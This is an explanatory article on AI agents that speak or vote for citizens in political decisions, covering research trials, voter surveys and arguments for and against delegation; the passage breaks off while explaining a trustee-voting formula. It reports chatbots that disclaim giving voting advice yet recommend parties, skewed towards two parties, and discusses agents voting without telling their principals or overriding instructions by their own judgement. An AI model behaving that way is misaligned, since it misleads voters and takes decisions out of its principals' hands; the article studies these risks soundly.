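# AI agents that represent citizens and parties in political decisions

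## What a political representative agent is

A political representative agent is a computer program that takes part in a collective decision on behalf of its principal, a citizen, party or organised group that is absent from the meeting, negotiation or ballot. Depending on its authority, the agent may state its principal's position, argue for it, bargain over it or cast a vote. Most of today's agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Engineers and political theorists were writing about software agents in democratic life some twenty years ago, but it became practical to build and test agents that speak for a particular person only with language models.

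### How an agent built on a language model works

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. On its own, it keeps no record of earlier conversations and can only write. Developers turn it into an agent by building ordinary software around it.

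The software first gives the model standing instructions covering whom the agent acts for, the topic and what the agent may do. It also keeps a memory, such as notes from an interview with the principal or a list of past votes and corrections, and shows it to the model when it is relevant. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software carries it out, for example by fetching a bill, posting a message or submitting a ranking. The software shows the model the current state of the discussion, the model produces a next step, and the software executes it and adds the result to the text. This loop repeats until the task ends or a rule stops it.

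In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind had an agent interview each participant about a policy topic and then speak for that person in a discussion with other agents. A separate model, the Policy Writer, drafted a policy and revised it as the agents made their arguments. The group had to divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, data minimisation and personal ownership of data.

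In that design, the speaking order and the drafting model are part of the mechanism, the rules that turn participants' messages or votes into a collective result. The part of a mechanism that combines votes, rankings or budgets is its aggregation rule, and the most familiar one is majority voting. Distinguishing the agent from the mechanism helps locate the cause when something goes wrong. In a run with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that agents who spoke later had more influence on the final budget, a problem that better interviews with the principals would not have fixed.

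Two citizens' agents will often run on the same model. Only their instructions and memory make them represent different people, and where those don't cover a question, the model falls back on patterns from its training. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give Moltbook, a social media site where AI agents do the posting, as a warning. Each agent there has a human owner, but nothing ties what the agent posts to what the owner thinks, so the agent doesn't represent its owner. On Habermolt, a public platform Low and Duys built for people's agents to deliberate on their behalf, an agent must interview its user before it can join a discussion.

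### Adviser, mediator, simulation, representative

Language models already do several jobs in politics, and people easily confuse these jobs because the same model can do all of them. Suppose a legislature is considering a ban on social media for children under 15, and a parent has mixed feelings about it.

If the parent asks a chatbot for the arguments, or for the candidates who support the ban, and then votes, the chatbot is an adviser. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He explained that he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he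 chose. He remains responsible for his vote, but the company behind the chatbot is responsible for the quality of what it supplied, even if it included a disclaimer. Erikson (2026) points out in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that chatbots often state that they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway.

A mediator works for a whole group and does not represent any individual member. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that in proper deliberation the better argument prevails over coercion and bargaining power. Participants write down their opinions, the system drafts candidate statements for the group, and it uses the participants' critiques to write further drafts. On the social media ban, it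 might take in the views of parents, teenagers and teachers and propose a text that most of them could sign. Anthis and colleagues report that participants often preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators, but this preference doesn't show that the statements were good policy. The members of the group decide whether to adopt a statement and are responsible for that decision, while whoever runs the system is responsible for a draft that leaves out somebody's objection. A mediator can process far more contributions than a human facilitator, but the parent and every other participant must still supply their own when the process needs them.

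Researchers can also leave out the parent and ask a model what such a parent would probably say. They use digital twins, which are models built from data on a person or party to predict what that person or party would say or choose. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a study of this kind from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between random pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and the researchers fine-tuned six language models on those choices. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of the volunteers gave a closer estimate of what all the volunteers preferred than the sample alone. A simulation of the social media ban would also produce an estimate, as an opinion poll does. The researcher would be responsible for its accuracy, and an official who acted on it would be responsible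 for the action, because the people whose data was used would not have made any decision.

The parent's representative agent would go further by presenting the parent's view in the discussion, responding to other agents and perhaps ranking the final proposals, and the organisers would count that ranking as the parent's. Responsibility is harder to assign here. The parent chose to send the agent and gave it a mandate, which sets out the decisions it may take, the instructions it must follow and the cases it must refer back. But the developer decided what the interview asks, and Low and Duys, who ran a deliberation on this ban, describe how much the questions can affect the answer. A parent who is asked how worried they are about children's mental health online leans towards the ban, but the same parent leans against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The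 parent may be held responsible for a position that the developer's choice of question helped to produce, which is a strong reason to let the parent see and correct it before it counts.

A representative agent differs from a digital twin in having authority to act for someone, though the underlying technology may be identical. An accurate prediction of someone's vote does not give anyone permission to cast it. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) similarly compares the citizen's agent to a hired lawyer rather than a political clone, because a lawyer brings expertise and follows the client's instructions.

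One project can contain several of these roles, so a reader of the research has to check who or what is standing in for whom. In one experiment by Anthis and colleagues, with 5,947 deliberations, language models played the citizens, agents represented those simulated citizens, and the Policy Writer mediated. The experiment can show how the mechanism responds when agents behave differently, but not whether a living person would feel well represented, and the researchers say they did not intend the simulated citizens as accurate forecasts of human behaviour. They ran a separate trial with people for that reason.

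### From e-democracy to augmented democracy

Recent papers usually trace the idea to three works, which proposed rather different things. One of them, *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy* (Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi, 2005), addresses a software engineering problem. It proposes giving defined roles to mobile agents, which are programs that can move from one computer to another across a network and continue running there. The roles were meant to make it easier for developers to write applications for political activities such as attending a convention or voting for a candidate.

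Two years later, Hilbert's *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory* described eight scenarios for democracy in a digital society, the most futuristic of which he named "deliberationware". In it, software agents feed everybody's opinions into a single system, which classifies the texts, maps the arguments and looks for a common will. Later authors, including Anthis and colleagues, list deliberationware as an early proposal for political proxies. This doesn't quite match Hilbert's own summary, in which the system finds the common will without any need for delegation or representation. In the terms used above, it is closer to a mediator. Hilbert saw that the difficulty would lie in who programs the rules of participation and decision. He was also wary of digital voting in general, and judged voting from home undemocratic, partly because nobody can guarantee that the voter is free from pressure.

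César Hidalgo made the modern proposal in 2018 and called it augmented democracy. (Lavi credits the 2018 idea to Gudiño, who worked with Hidalgo on a later study.) *Augmented Democracy* defines it as using digital twins to expand people's ability to take part directly in a large volume of democratic decisions. The argument for it is that parties offer bundles of policies, which voters must accept whole. This saves voters from judging hundreds of separate proposals, but there may be no bundle that suits a given voter well. Gudiño-Rosero explains that if software did some of that work, citizens could have a say on each proposal separately. The result would be somewhere between representative and direct democracy. Lavi extends the idea to an agent for every citizen that votes on every legislative proposal. Each citizen decides how much freedom the agent has and when to step in personally.

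None of these authors could have tested much of this before language models. Hilbert's system depended on automatic text classification and on tools for displaying arguments, which can sort what people have written but cannot converse with them. A language model can question a citizen in ordinary language, read a draft policy and write a reply that draws on both. Anthis and colleagues attribute the lack of major empirical tests in the earlier period to limited technical capability. Language models removed that obstacle by handling language better, but a fluent agent may still misstate its principal's view, and its fluency can make the mistake harder to notice.

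### Where things stand in late 2026

Representative agents exist in trials and on research platforms. In the largest trial described here, Anthis and colleagues had 746 people go through three processes: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent to one, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, but participants preferred the agents to the single system. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. These figures are encouraging, but people who took part directly talked with four AI agents playing other people, so the trial provides little evidence of how agents would compare with a discussion among actual citizens. Work on parties is at an earlier stage. Gudiño-Rosero has built agents for individual Swiss lawmakers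 from their parliamentary records and grouped them into digital twins of their parties.

The adviser has spread much further among the public. Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen surveyed 2,137 adults in the United Kingdom for *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) and found that 4.5% had used AI to help decide how to vote, while 14.1% were open to doing so. About a fifth (20.3%) got political information from chatbots, compared with 9% in a separate survey in 2024. The sample matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but 93.1% had used a chatbot before, so it may lean towards people comfortable with the technology.

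The Dutch figures measure intentions. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) asked 1,220 people how likely they were to consult a chatbot about candidates, parties or election issues. One in ten thought it likely, 13% said they might, and 77% thought it unlikely. The share who thought it likely was 17.2% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5.9% among those over 55. The question covers more than asking whom to vote for, so the Dutch 10% and the British 4.5% do not measure the same thing.

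Two other surveys asked about use in a particular election.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK adults, 2026 | Have used AI to help decide how to vote | 4.5% |
| UK adults, 2026 | Open to doing so in future | 14.1% |
| Dutch citizens, 2025 | Likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, parties or issues | 10% |
| Scottish Parliament election, May 2026 | Used a chatbot to help decide their vote | 7% |
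| US adults, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |

The Scottish figure comes from the University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI*, which puts the share among 16 to 24-year-olds at 13%. In the United States, 40% of the 8% wanted suggestions on how to vote, or roughly 3% of all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). These groups are small, but large enough to matter in a close race if the advice favors one side.

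The Dutch data protection authority compared several chatbots with the country's established voting aids in 2025 and found that the chatbots favoured two parties, according to a summary by de León and colleagues. The top recommendation was the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Several other parties hardly ever came up, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly. Polls at the time gave the two parties about 20% and 16% of the vote, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025).

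A voter can ignore bad advice, but if those chatbots had cast the votes, their mistakes would have been concentrated on the same two parties instead of cancelling out. Correlated errors like these are more dangerous to a system of representative agents than the same number of scattered mistakes.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal imposed a blanket ban on chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far and would rather have independent auditors test the advice. Conventional voting aids mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, and a chatbot that answers any question without judgement might reach the others.

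## Whether a citizen's political decisions should be delegated to an agent

Proposals for representative agents differ a good deal in what the agent may do, but the argument for having one hardly varies. Hidalgo made it for augmented democracy. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make it at greater length in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that surveys thousands of people across 70 countries, makes a version of it for agents in work and commerce as well as politics. As premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

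1. Governments take far more decisions than a citizen has hours to study.
2. Decision-makers tend to neglect people who stay away.
3. Parties and candidates offer bundles of policies, and few voters like everything in any of them.
4. An agent with a good record of a citizen's views could speak or vote for her on each issue separately, and take up little of her time.
5. Citizens should therefore be able to delegate at least some of their political decisions to agents.

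### The case for delegation

Citizens almost certainly lack the time to follow every bill. *A bold idea to replace politicians*, Video Highlight's summary of Hidalgo's TED talk, reports his example of the US Congress, which considered over 6,000 bills in one session. Spending ten minutes on each, which is not long for a bill, would take 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work. Hidalgo also points to low participation in places that have invited people to decide directly. Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million in one round of its Decide Madrid scheme, yet only a few proposals ever got more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual, which asks the public simple questions about Senate bills, had run for over a decade and still drew only a few thousand votes per bill. Doubt that anyone will act on the result is a poor explanation for the low participation in Madrid, given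 the money involved.

Kevin Elliott argues that citizens have a duty to vote because representatives may neglect or misunderstand the interests of groups that don't, an argument Saunders (2025) examines in *A Critique of Elliott's Duty to Vote*. An agent would be a less demanding remedy than a duty to vote. Schneier and Sanders note that turnout is often lower among less affluent people, and expect that equal access to agents would narrow the gap. It would do so only if people who don't vote now used agents, which would still require them to complete an interview and correct the agent's mistakes. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman warns that direct democracy may favour citizens with more education, leisure and motivation, whether or not software does the voting.

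When citizens vote for parties that bundle many positions together, the winner can be a party that most of them disagree with on every issue. Suppose two parties, A and B, disagree on three issues, and five citizens each vote for the party they agree with more often. Two citizens side with A on everything. The other three each side with A on one issue, a different one for each citizen, and with B on the other two. B wins the election by three votes to two, but if the five had voted issue by issue, A's whole programme would have passed, with three votes out of five on each issue. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox.

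Real voters depart from their side's programme. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, by Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo, used data from Brazil's 2022 election to compare language models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that citizens always favour proposals from their own political side. The models predicted individual choices more accurately, so an agent could pass on preferences that a party label leaves out.

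But whoever puts together a bundle of policies also has to work out how to pay for them. Voters who decide issue by issue can approve every new service and reject every tax that would fund it. Hidalgo expects people to rewrite a bill until it gains enough support, which addresses unpopular bills but not popular bills that are incompatible with each other.

The Collective Intelligence Project illustrates what an agent would add with an imagined law to phase out petrol vehicles. Each citizen's agent would estimate how the law would affect her family's finances and the air she breathes, and legislators would see the terms on which a constituency might accept it. Whether an agent can do this accurately is an empirical question. Hidalgo thought the software of his day was nowhere near good enough.

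Even if an agent can represent a citizen's views well enough, the case for delegating her decisions to it also assumes that the point of her participation is to get her view into the decision. Supporters of delegation seldom state this premise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on improving democratic institutions with AI for often relying on strong, unstated assumptions about how democracy works. This premise seems to be one of them, and most objections to delegation are objections to it.

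### A vote the citizen never hears about

A case in which the agent makes no error can separate these objections from ordinary worries about error. Suppose Ruth's city holds a vote on raising bus fares to pay for night services. Her agent votes yes, as Ruth would have done if she had known about the vote, but she never learns that it took place.

Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise* is a more extreme version. As *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) retells it, a supercomputer called Multivac interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern. Ruth's city is more democratic, because everyone has a ballot, and it is closer to existing software. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where users set how often their agent looks for new deliberations. The agent joins those for which it rates its notes on the user as sufficient,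 and writes an opinion without contacting her. Users may not know about most of the deliberations their agents join, but this matters less than it would in lawmaking, because the platform only produces statements.

The argument that agents would help absent citizens depends on what the agents predict. If Ruth usually skips local votes, an agent that copied her behaviour faithfully would abstain, and her interests would be as easy to neglect as before. To increase turnout, the agent would have to predict how she would choose if she took part, and vote that way.

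### Whether there is a view to transmit

Ruth has never thought about night buses. She might say yes when she reads the ballot paper, no after an evening studying the transport budget, and yes again after talking to a nurse who works nights. It is unclear which of these answers the agent should predict.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they are asked, and that there is no collective will, independent of some procedure, that a machine could detect. Lechterman finds that what he calls data democracy, the proposal to infer what citizens want from data such as their purchases and searches, assumes instead that people form their preferences before and apart from politics. Schneier and Sanders, although they favour agents, raise the same difficulty in AI Frontiers. They trace it to Aristotle's idea of politics as a form of self-development, and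 say that education, discussion and debate create political preferences.

The best reply is that people can do much of this work in their own heads, without a meeting. Revel and Pénigaud call this "deliberation within", a phrase from the political theorist Robert Goodin, and suggest that a language model could encourage it by asking for reasons, requesting clarification and presenting contrary facts and testimony. They have in mind a tool that helps people think and then summarises their conclusions, and they oppose letting it make binding decisions. An agent that questioned Ruth this way about night buses would help her form a view as well as record it. Ordinary elections don't require more thought than this, since a ballot counts however briefly the voter considered it.

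This works for an agent that asks the citizen, but Ruth's agent didn't ask her, so nothing prompted her to think. That may not matter on a question she settled long ago, such as whether the city should fluoridate its water, because her answer would be the same in any of the settings. On a new question, the objection holds even against a perfect predictor, because somebody must first choose the conditions under which it predicts her decision. If the developer chooses them, the developer partly determines her vote.

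### Minds that deliberation would change

Deliberative democrats, who think public decisions should follow from an exchange of reasons, want discussion to change participants' views. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) review evidence that participants in organised forums learn facts about the policy, adopt more moderate positions, and become readier to accept outcomes they didn't want at first. Enríquez and colleagues conclude that these benefits depend on humans taking part in the discussion. They would let AI summarise, translate and moderate, but keep it away from formal decisions.

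The trial by Anthis and colleagues fits this. Participants changed their policy views under all three processes, but they changed them more by joining the discussion than by sending an agent. An agent had at least interviewed them on the topic first, whereas Ruth had no such interview. Low and colleagues concede that on Habermolt, any change of mind now happens mostly among the agents. A user may still reconsider after reading the winning statement, but there is no way to tell from the platform whether the statement or something she came across elsewhere changed her mind.

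The Collective Intelligence Project plans to test whether models can forecast how a group's answers shift after a deliberation. If they could do this for one person, Ruth's agent could vote as she would have voted after a weekend of discussion, which would sometimes mean voting against what she thinks now. Ruth would have good reason to be annoyed, because her vote would then reflect a prediction of what she would think if she were better informed, and she would lose the say she has today.

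A sounder reply is that few people deliberate now. Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues, and Revel and Pénigaud put the share of people who accept an invitation at about 8 to 13%. For nearly everyone else, the agent replaces no deliberation. Hidalgo hopes agents will lead to more deliberation, with newspapers or universities publishing how a "congress of avatars" would vote and people arguing about the result. That is plausible for an unofficial trial whose results people hear about, but it can't help Ruth, who has heard nothing. When the fares go up, she will have missed the arguments for the increase, including any that would have reconciled her to paying it. An accurate vote doesn't make up for that, so this objection also holds even if the agent's predictions are perfect, although it is weaker against an agent that reports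 back.

### The vote as the citizen's own act

If Ruth's neighbour takes her car without asking, he doesn't have her permission, even if she would happily have lent it to him. What she would have agreed to is information about her, which doesn't authorise him to act. Voting seems more like lending the car than answering a survey, because a citizen who votes helps to impose a rule on other people.

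Lechterman describes a recent philosophical argument that democracy matters partly because it lets people see their social world as their own work. On this view, policies that come from elsewhere would leave people alienated even from results they like. He applies the argument to a machine that governs by its own judgement, but Ruth's position is similar, because she lives under a fare increase that she officially supported but had no hand in. Low and Duys make the related complaint that once somebody has built a digital twin, the person it copies has no further say in how it represents them.

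Revel and Pénigaud give three further reasons for refusing to replace voting with a sophisticated AI process. Consent to political power has to be informed, so everyone must be able to see what the rules are and that everyone else can see them too. People can follow a count of ballots, but not the way a language model weighs text. Citizens also need equal control over the result, and nobody can verify that the model gave each contribution the same attention. Finally, somebody must answer for the decision, and a model can't, because it will produce a plausible justification for almost anything and faces no consequences if the justification is bad.

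These objections concern systems that read everyone's opinions and announce a result, as Multivac did, and some of them don't apply to Ruth's agent. If every agent casts one ballot and officials count the ballots as usual, the count is as transparent as before. The obscure step comes earlier, when software turns notes about Ruth into a yes vote. Perfect prediction would solve that problem if anyone could verify it, but someone would still need to answer for the vote. If the night buses fail and a neighbour asks Ruth why she voted for them, she can't tell him, because she doesn't know that she did.

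The natural answer is that people often act through others. Someone who pays her rent by standing order has still paid it in a month when she forgets about it. Similarly, if electoral law allowed it, Ruth might have told her agent to vote on all local transport questions without consulting her. The neighbour could then ask her why she gave that instruction, and she could answer. How far this restores her authorship of the votes depends on the mandate. Ruth decides a good deal if she tells the agent to "vote for cheaper buses", but very little if she tells it to "vote as I would", and even less if the instruction is six years old. Hidalgo raises the possibility of giving preferences an expiry date.

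A simpler remedy is for the designer to have the agent tell Ruth about each vote beforehand. One proposal on *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?*, a page on the Canton of Geneva's public participation site, describes a digital twin that votes exactly as the citizen would, but first sends her a message explaining how it intends to vote and why. She can change its criteria, correct the decision and check afterwards that the vote went in as intended. At ten seconds each, reading one-line messages about 6,000 bills would take about 17 hours a year, compared with 1,000 hours to give each bill ten minutes. The messages would not make Ruth well informed, and she would soon skim them. But she would know that the votes were happening and could stop one, which is most of what she loses in the hard case.

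It is unclear how much authorship is worth. Lechterman admits that many people might give it up for a large enough reduction in injustice. He cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, though replacing politicians is a smaller step than giving up one's own vote.

### Civic skill

Schneier and Sanders write in AI Frontiers that the most basic concern about their own proposal is that people get worse at what they stop doing. Few people today can drive a horse and buggy, and hardly anyone minds, but a society that forgot how to do democracy would have lost something it still needed. They also fear a loop in which people come to believe the AI's version of their preferences and lose any convictions of their own. A policy paper from IE University likewise lists handing judgement over to automated systems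 among the routes to democratic erosion, and warns that the decline would look like convenience and efficiency.

*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026), by contrast, describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which those who used AI models to research political questions became more accurate and better at telling true information from false. The gains were about as large as those from ordinary internet searches. This supports using AI as an adviser, but it does not necessarily apply to representative agents, because the participants asked questions and read the answers, which full delegation spares people from doing. The experiment also does not show whether people keep a skill after years of not using it.

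Supporters can also argue that citizens may have little skill to lose. Schneier and Sanders point out that most parents who care about their children's education haven't read the school's set texts, and that no citizen of a modern state can form opinions on most of what it does. Delegating those matters to an agent takes away no practice, though losing skill is a more serious worry for the few decisions that people now think about.

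Greater accuracy makes this problem worse. People check an agent that makes mistakes, and reading those mistakes gives them some practice in thinking about politics. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted opinions through a Habermolt-hosted agent had ever revised one, even though those agents were far from perfect. With a perfect agent, Ruth would have no practical reason to check. After ten years, it might still predict her views flawlessly, but they would be the views of someone who hadn't considered a political question in all that time.

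### The appearance of consent

A government can learn from an election result what people chose and how many made the effort to vote. When voting takes almost no effort, turnout is no longer useful information.

*The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) makes a broader argument about citizens' initiatives, in which people gather signatures to force a public vote on a law. Altman has long argued that initiatives act as safety valves for discontent. AI makes them cheaper and more frequent by drafting the text, finding likely signatories and tailoring the persuasion to each voter. In his hypothetical 2029 example, opaque networks finance a model that drafts an initiative for mass deportation and gets it onto the ballot within weeks. Fake personas posing as mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for it online, and it passes with 58% of the vote. The procedure works as its designers intended,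 but nobody can tell what people thought before the campaign influenced their sense of public opinion.

Altman's argument is about campaigners with fake supporters, so it only partly applies to Ruth, a real citizen with an honest agent. His concern about effort still applies. Low and colleagues raise it for agents in their impact statement, where they warn that agents that misrepresent their users could quietly distort decisions "while creating the appearance of broad participation", and that the people affected might never notice. This might look like a fictional election in The Fulcrum, where turnout reaches nearly 90% and agents cast about a third of the votes. Roughly 60% of the electorate voted without an agent, which is a respectable figure, but a government that advertised 90% would overstate the number of people who took part by half.

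Perfect prediction removes the distortion Low and colleagues describe, because every ballot matches the vote its principal would have cast. But Ruth still appears to have taken part, because she counts towards the turnout, and a minister could cite her as someone who accepted the outcome.

Disclosure would meet this objection almost completely, if separate figures were published for people who voted, agents that voted on an instruction about that issue, and agents that voted on a general mandate. The 90% would then mislead nobody. No reply to the objection from authorship is as complete. The weakness of disclosure is political, because whoever wins the vote will want to quote the larger number. Altman's remedies concern both disclosure and pace. They include watermarks on AI-generated material, independent audits of algorithms and, according to democracy.community's *Will AI Produce a Permanent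 Plebiscite?*, a cooling-off period. A delay before an initiative goes to the vote would also give people like Ruth time to find out about it.

### Abstention, party cues and a human proxy

All these objections assume that, without the agent, Ruth would read the transport budget, argue with her neighbours and walk to the polling station. Few citizens do all of this, so in most cases the agent would replace less effort than that.

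An agent would often vote for someone who would otherwise have abstained. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* observes that many citizens already give up their civic role by abstaining, out of apathy or to make a point, and warns that AI may make giving it up even more convenient. If Ruth would have abstained anyway, the agent gets her interest in night buses counted, and she loses no practice or deliberation. But abstention accurately records that she didn't take part, and when someone abstains in protest, an agent's vote would erase that protest.

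If Ruth does vote, she may well follow her party. Enríquez and colleagues note that citizens with more information than they can process fall back on partisan shortcuts, emotional reactions and group identity. The Brazilian results suggest that an agent would reflect her views on particular issues better than a party label does. But a party takes its positions in public, where journalists can question its leader and Ruth's friends can tell her that it is wrong about the buses. Only Ruth can see how her agent has interpreted her views, so nobody checks that interpretation if she doesn't.

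Representative government already includes something that closely resembles the hard case. Ruth's member of parliament votes hundreds of times a year, and Ruth hears about perhaps five of those votes. Hidalgo reasons that if every digital twin copied the votes of its owner's elected representative, the result would be identical to present-day democracy, so he treats delegation to software as something a society can increase gradually. But Ruth's relation to the votes would change, because a member of parliament votes under her own name and has to defend the vote at the next election, while the twin's copy of that vote is recorded as Ruth's.

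Ruth could instead delegate to a person. Under liquid democracy, a voter passes her vote to someone she trusts, who may pass it on in turn. Hidalgo objects that this does little to relieve the shortage of attention, since the person at the end of the chain still has to study the bills. A human proxy may also have interests of her own, and on some issues will vote differently from Ruth. A perfect agent would match Ruth's choices far more accurately, but a sister who holds her proxy can learn something at the meeting, change her mind for a reason, and explain it to Ruth afterwards. Lechterman adds that professional politicians may bring expertise and negotiating skill that most citizens lack, and an agent designed to reproduce Ruth's choices would also reproduce the gaps in her knowledge.

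Delegation is therefore easiest to defend when Ruth would otherwise have abstained, already has a settled view, and hears about the vote in time to stop it. The case for it is weakest when the question is new and she would have considered it herself. She will easily miss such questions if the agent is so accurate that she stops checking its votes.

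## Choosing the decision and the agent's authority

A designer must choose which decisions an agent may take part in and how much it may do on each before its principal has to act. For example, Ruth might let her agent comment freely on bus timetables but forbid it to handle ballots.

Engineers have long graded machines' authority this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the levels of driving automation follow the same idea. For political agents, five levels cover the main choices: the agent informs, recommends, acts after confirmation, acts unless vetoed, or acts alone.

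### Five degrees of authority

If an agent's role is to inform, it tells Ruth that a vote on bus fares is coming, summarises the proposal and answers her questions. She still has to read, decide and vote. The danger is that the summary could leave out something important, such as the cost to daytime passengers, and still look complete. Ruth can at least compare it with what a newspaper or a neighbour says.

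If the agent also recommends a vote, Ruth only has to check its reasoning against her own views. This takes less work than forming a view from scratch, but she may skip it. If many voters skip it, the model's bias shifts the result, even though each of them cast her own ballot.

An agent that acts after confirmation fills in the ballot or writes the comment, then submits it once Ruth approves. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call this user an approver and worry that people who have stopped paying attention may rubber-stamp the agent's requests. They also point out that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may misjudge which actions are consequential.

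An agent that acts unless vetoed sends the same message, but Ruth's silence now counts as a yes. The digital twin proposed on Geneva's participation site works this way. If Ruth spends the week in hospital, an agent that needs her confirmation doesn't vote for her, but one that only waits for a veto casts a vote she never saw. Perhaps few people would use the veto even when they are well. Habermolt's users seldom revised their agents' opinions, although nothing binding depended on those opinions.

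At the top of the scale, the agent acts alone and leaves a log. Ruth writes the mandate beforehand and reads what happened afterward. Lavi proposes giving each citizen a bot that votes on every bill, and it would act alone for any citizen who never steps in. Feng and colleagues think the risks of full autonomy will usually outweigh the benefits, because small errors compound when nobody intervenes. They make an exception for closed environments, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. An unofficial parliament of agents, whose votes don't count, would qualify. According to EPFL's *Bericht Buergerversammlung KI 2025* (2025), members of a citizens' assembly on AI did not accept AI taking decisions in their place and asked for limits on how far AI systems can decide autonomously.

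None of these steps depends on how capable the model is. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so a designer can make a very capable agent ask before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent has. An agent cannot submit a ballot without a tool for doing so, however it interprets its instructions.

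A designer can enforce the mandate in ordinary software outside the language model. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this for agents on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Its permission policy is a function that takes the agent, the proposed action and the current state of the system, and returns "allow" or "deny". Because the answer depends on the current state, a permission can expire on a given date or run out once the agent has spent a set amount. Ruth's software could allow comments on transport until June and deny every ballot that lacks her confirmation. The check works only on things software can observe, such as dates, sums and types of vote, so it can't tell whether a question about bus fares has turned into one about fairness to the poor.

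Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse when the developer changed the model, the tools or the setting. A political mandate needs a similar rule, because a principal who tested her agent on one model hasn't agreed to a different one.

### Delegates, trustees and new facts

An agent anywhere on the scale also needs to know what to aim for when it uses its discretion. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament owed them his judgement, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Theorists call this kind of representative a trustee, while a delegate follows the instructions of the people who sent him. Burke objected to binding instructions partly because members of parliament heard the debate and voters 300 miles away did not, so the instructions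 would settle a question before anyone had discussed it.

Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that a representative uses independent judgement in the interest of the people represented, but must not be persistently at odds with their wishes without good reason. A representative who disagrees with them owes them an explanation.

Suppose that this time Ruth has instructed her agent to support the fare increase because it will pay for night buses. During the debate, the bus company reveals that it can't hire night drivers for another 18 months, though fares would rise now. An agent acting as a delegate would still vote yes because Ruth's instruction stands, while one acting as a trustee would vote no because she would be paying for a service that doesn't exist yet.

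A human representative would pick one and defend it. A language model with no rule for the situation might pick either, depending on the wording of its instructions and the leanings it acquired in training, and it would write a plausible justification either way, so two citizens who gave the same instruction could end up on opposite sides.

The mandate therefore has to record Ruth's reason as well as her position, so that the agent can apply one rule to both cases. The agent follows her instruction if the new fact leaves her reason intact (for example, the buses will be blue), but stops and asks her if the fact removes that reason. Ruth should choose a fallback in advance in case she doesn't reply before the deadline. Abstention seems safest, because by then the agent can no longer tell which vote she wants.

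An agent can also ask more easily than Burke could, because it can message its one principal, while he could not put every new fact to the whole of Bristol. The agent therefore has little excuse to cite distance as a reason for relying on its own judgement, although Ruth has limited attention for its questions.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when language models do rely on their judgement. They had a model write biographies of 100 varied American voters, then asked four models to vote on each voter's behalf. In the delegate condition, the model simply predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no. One version of this used a score from 0 to 100 for each of six consecutive five-year periods, and added the scores up:

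U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₁ for the next five, and so on. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes yes if the total for yes is higher.

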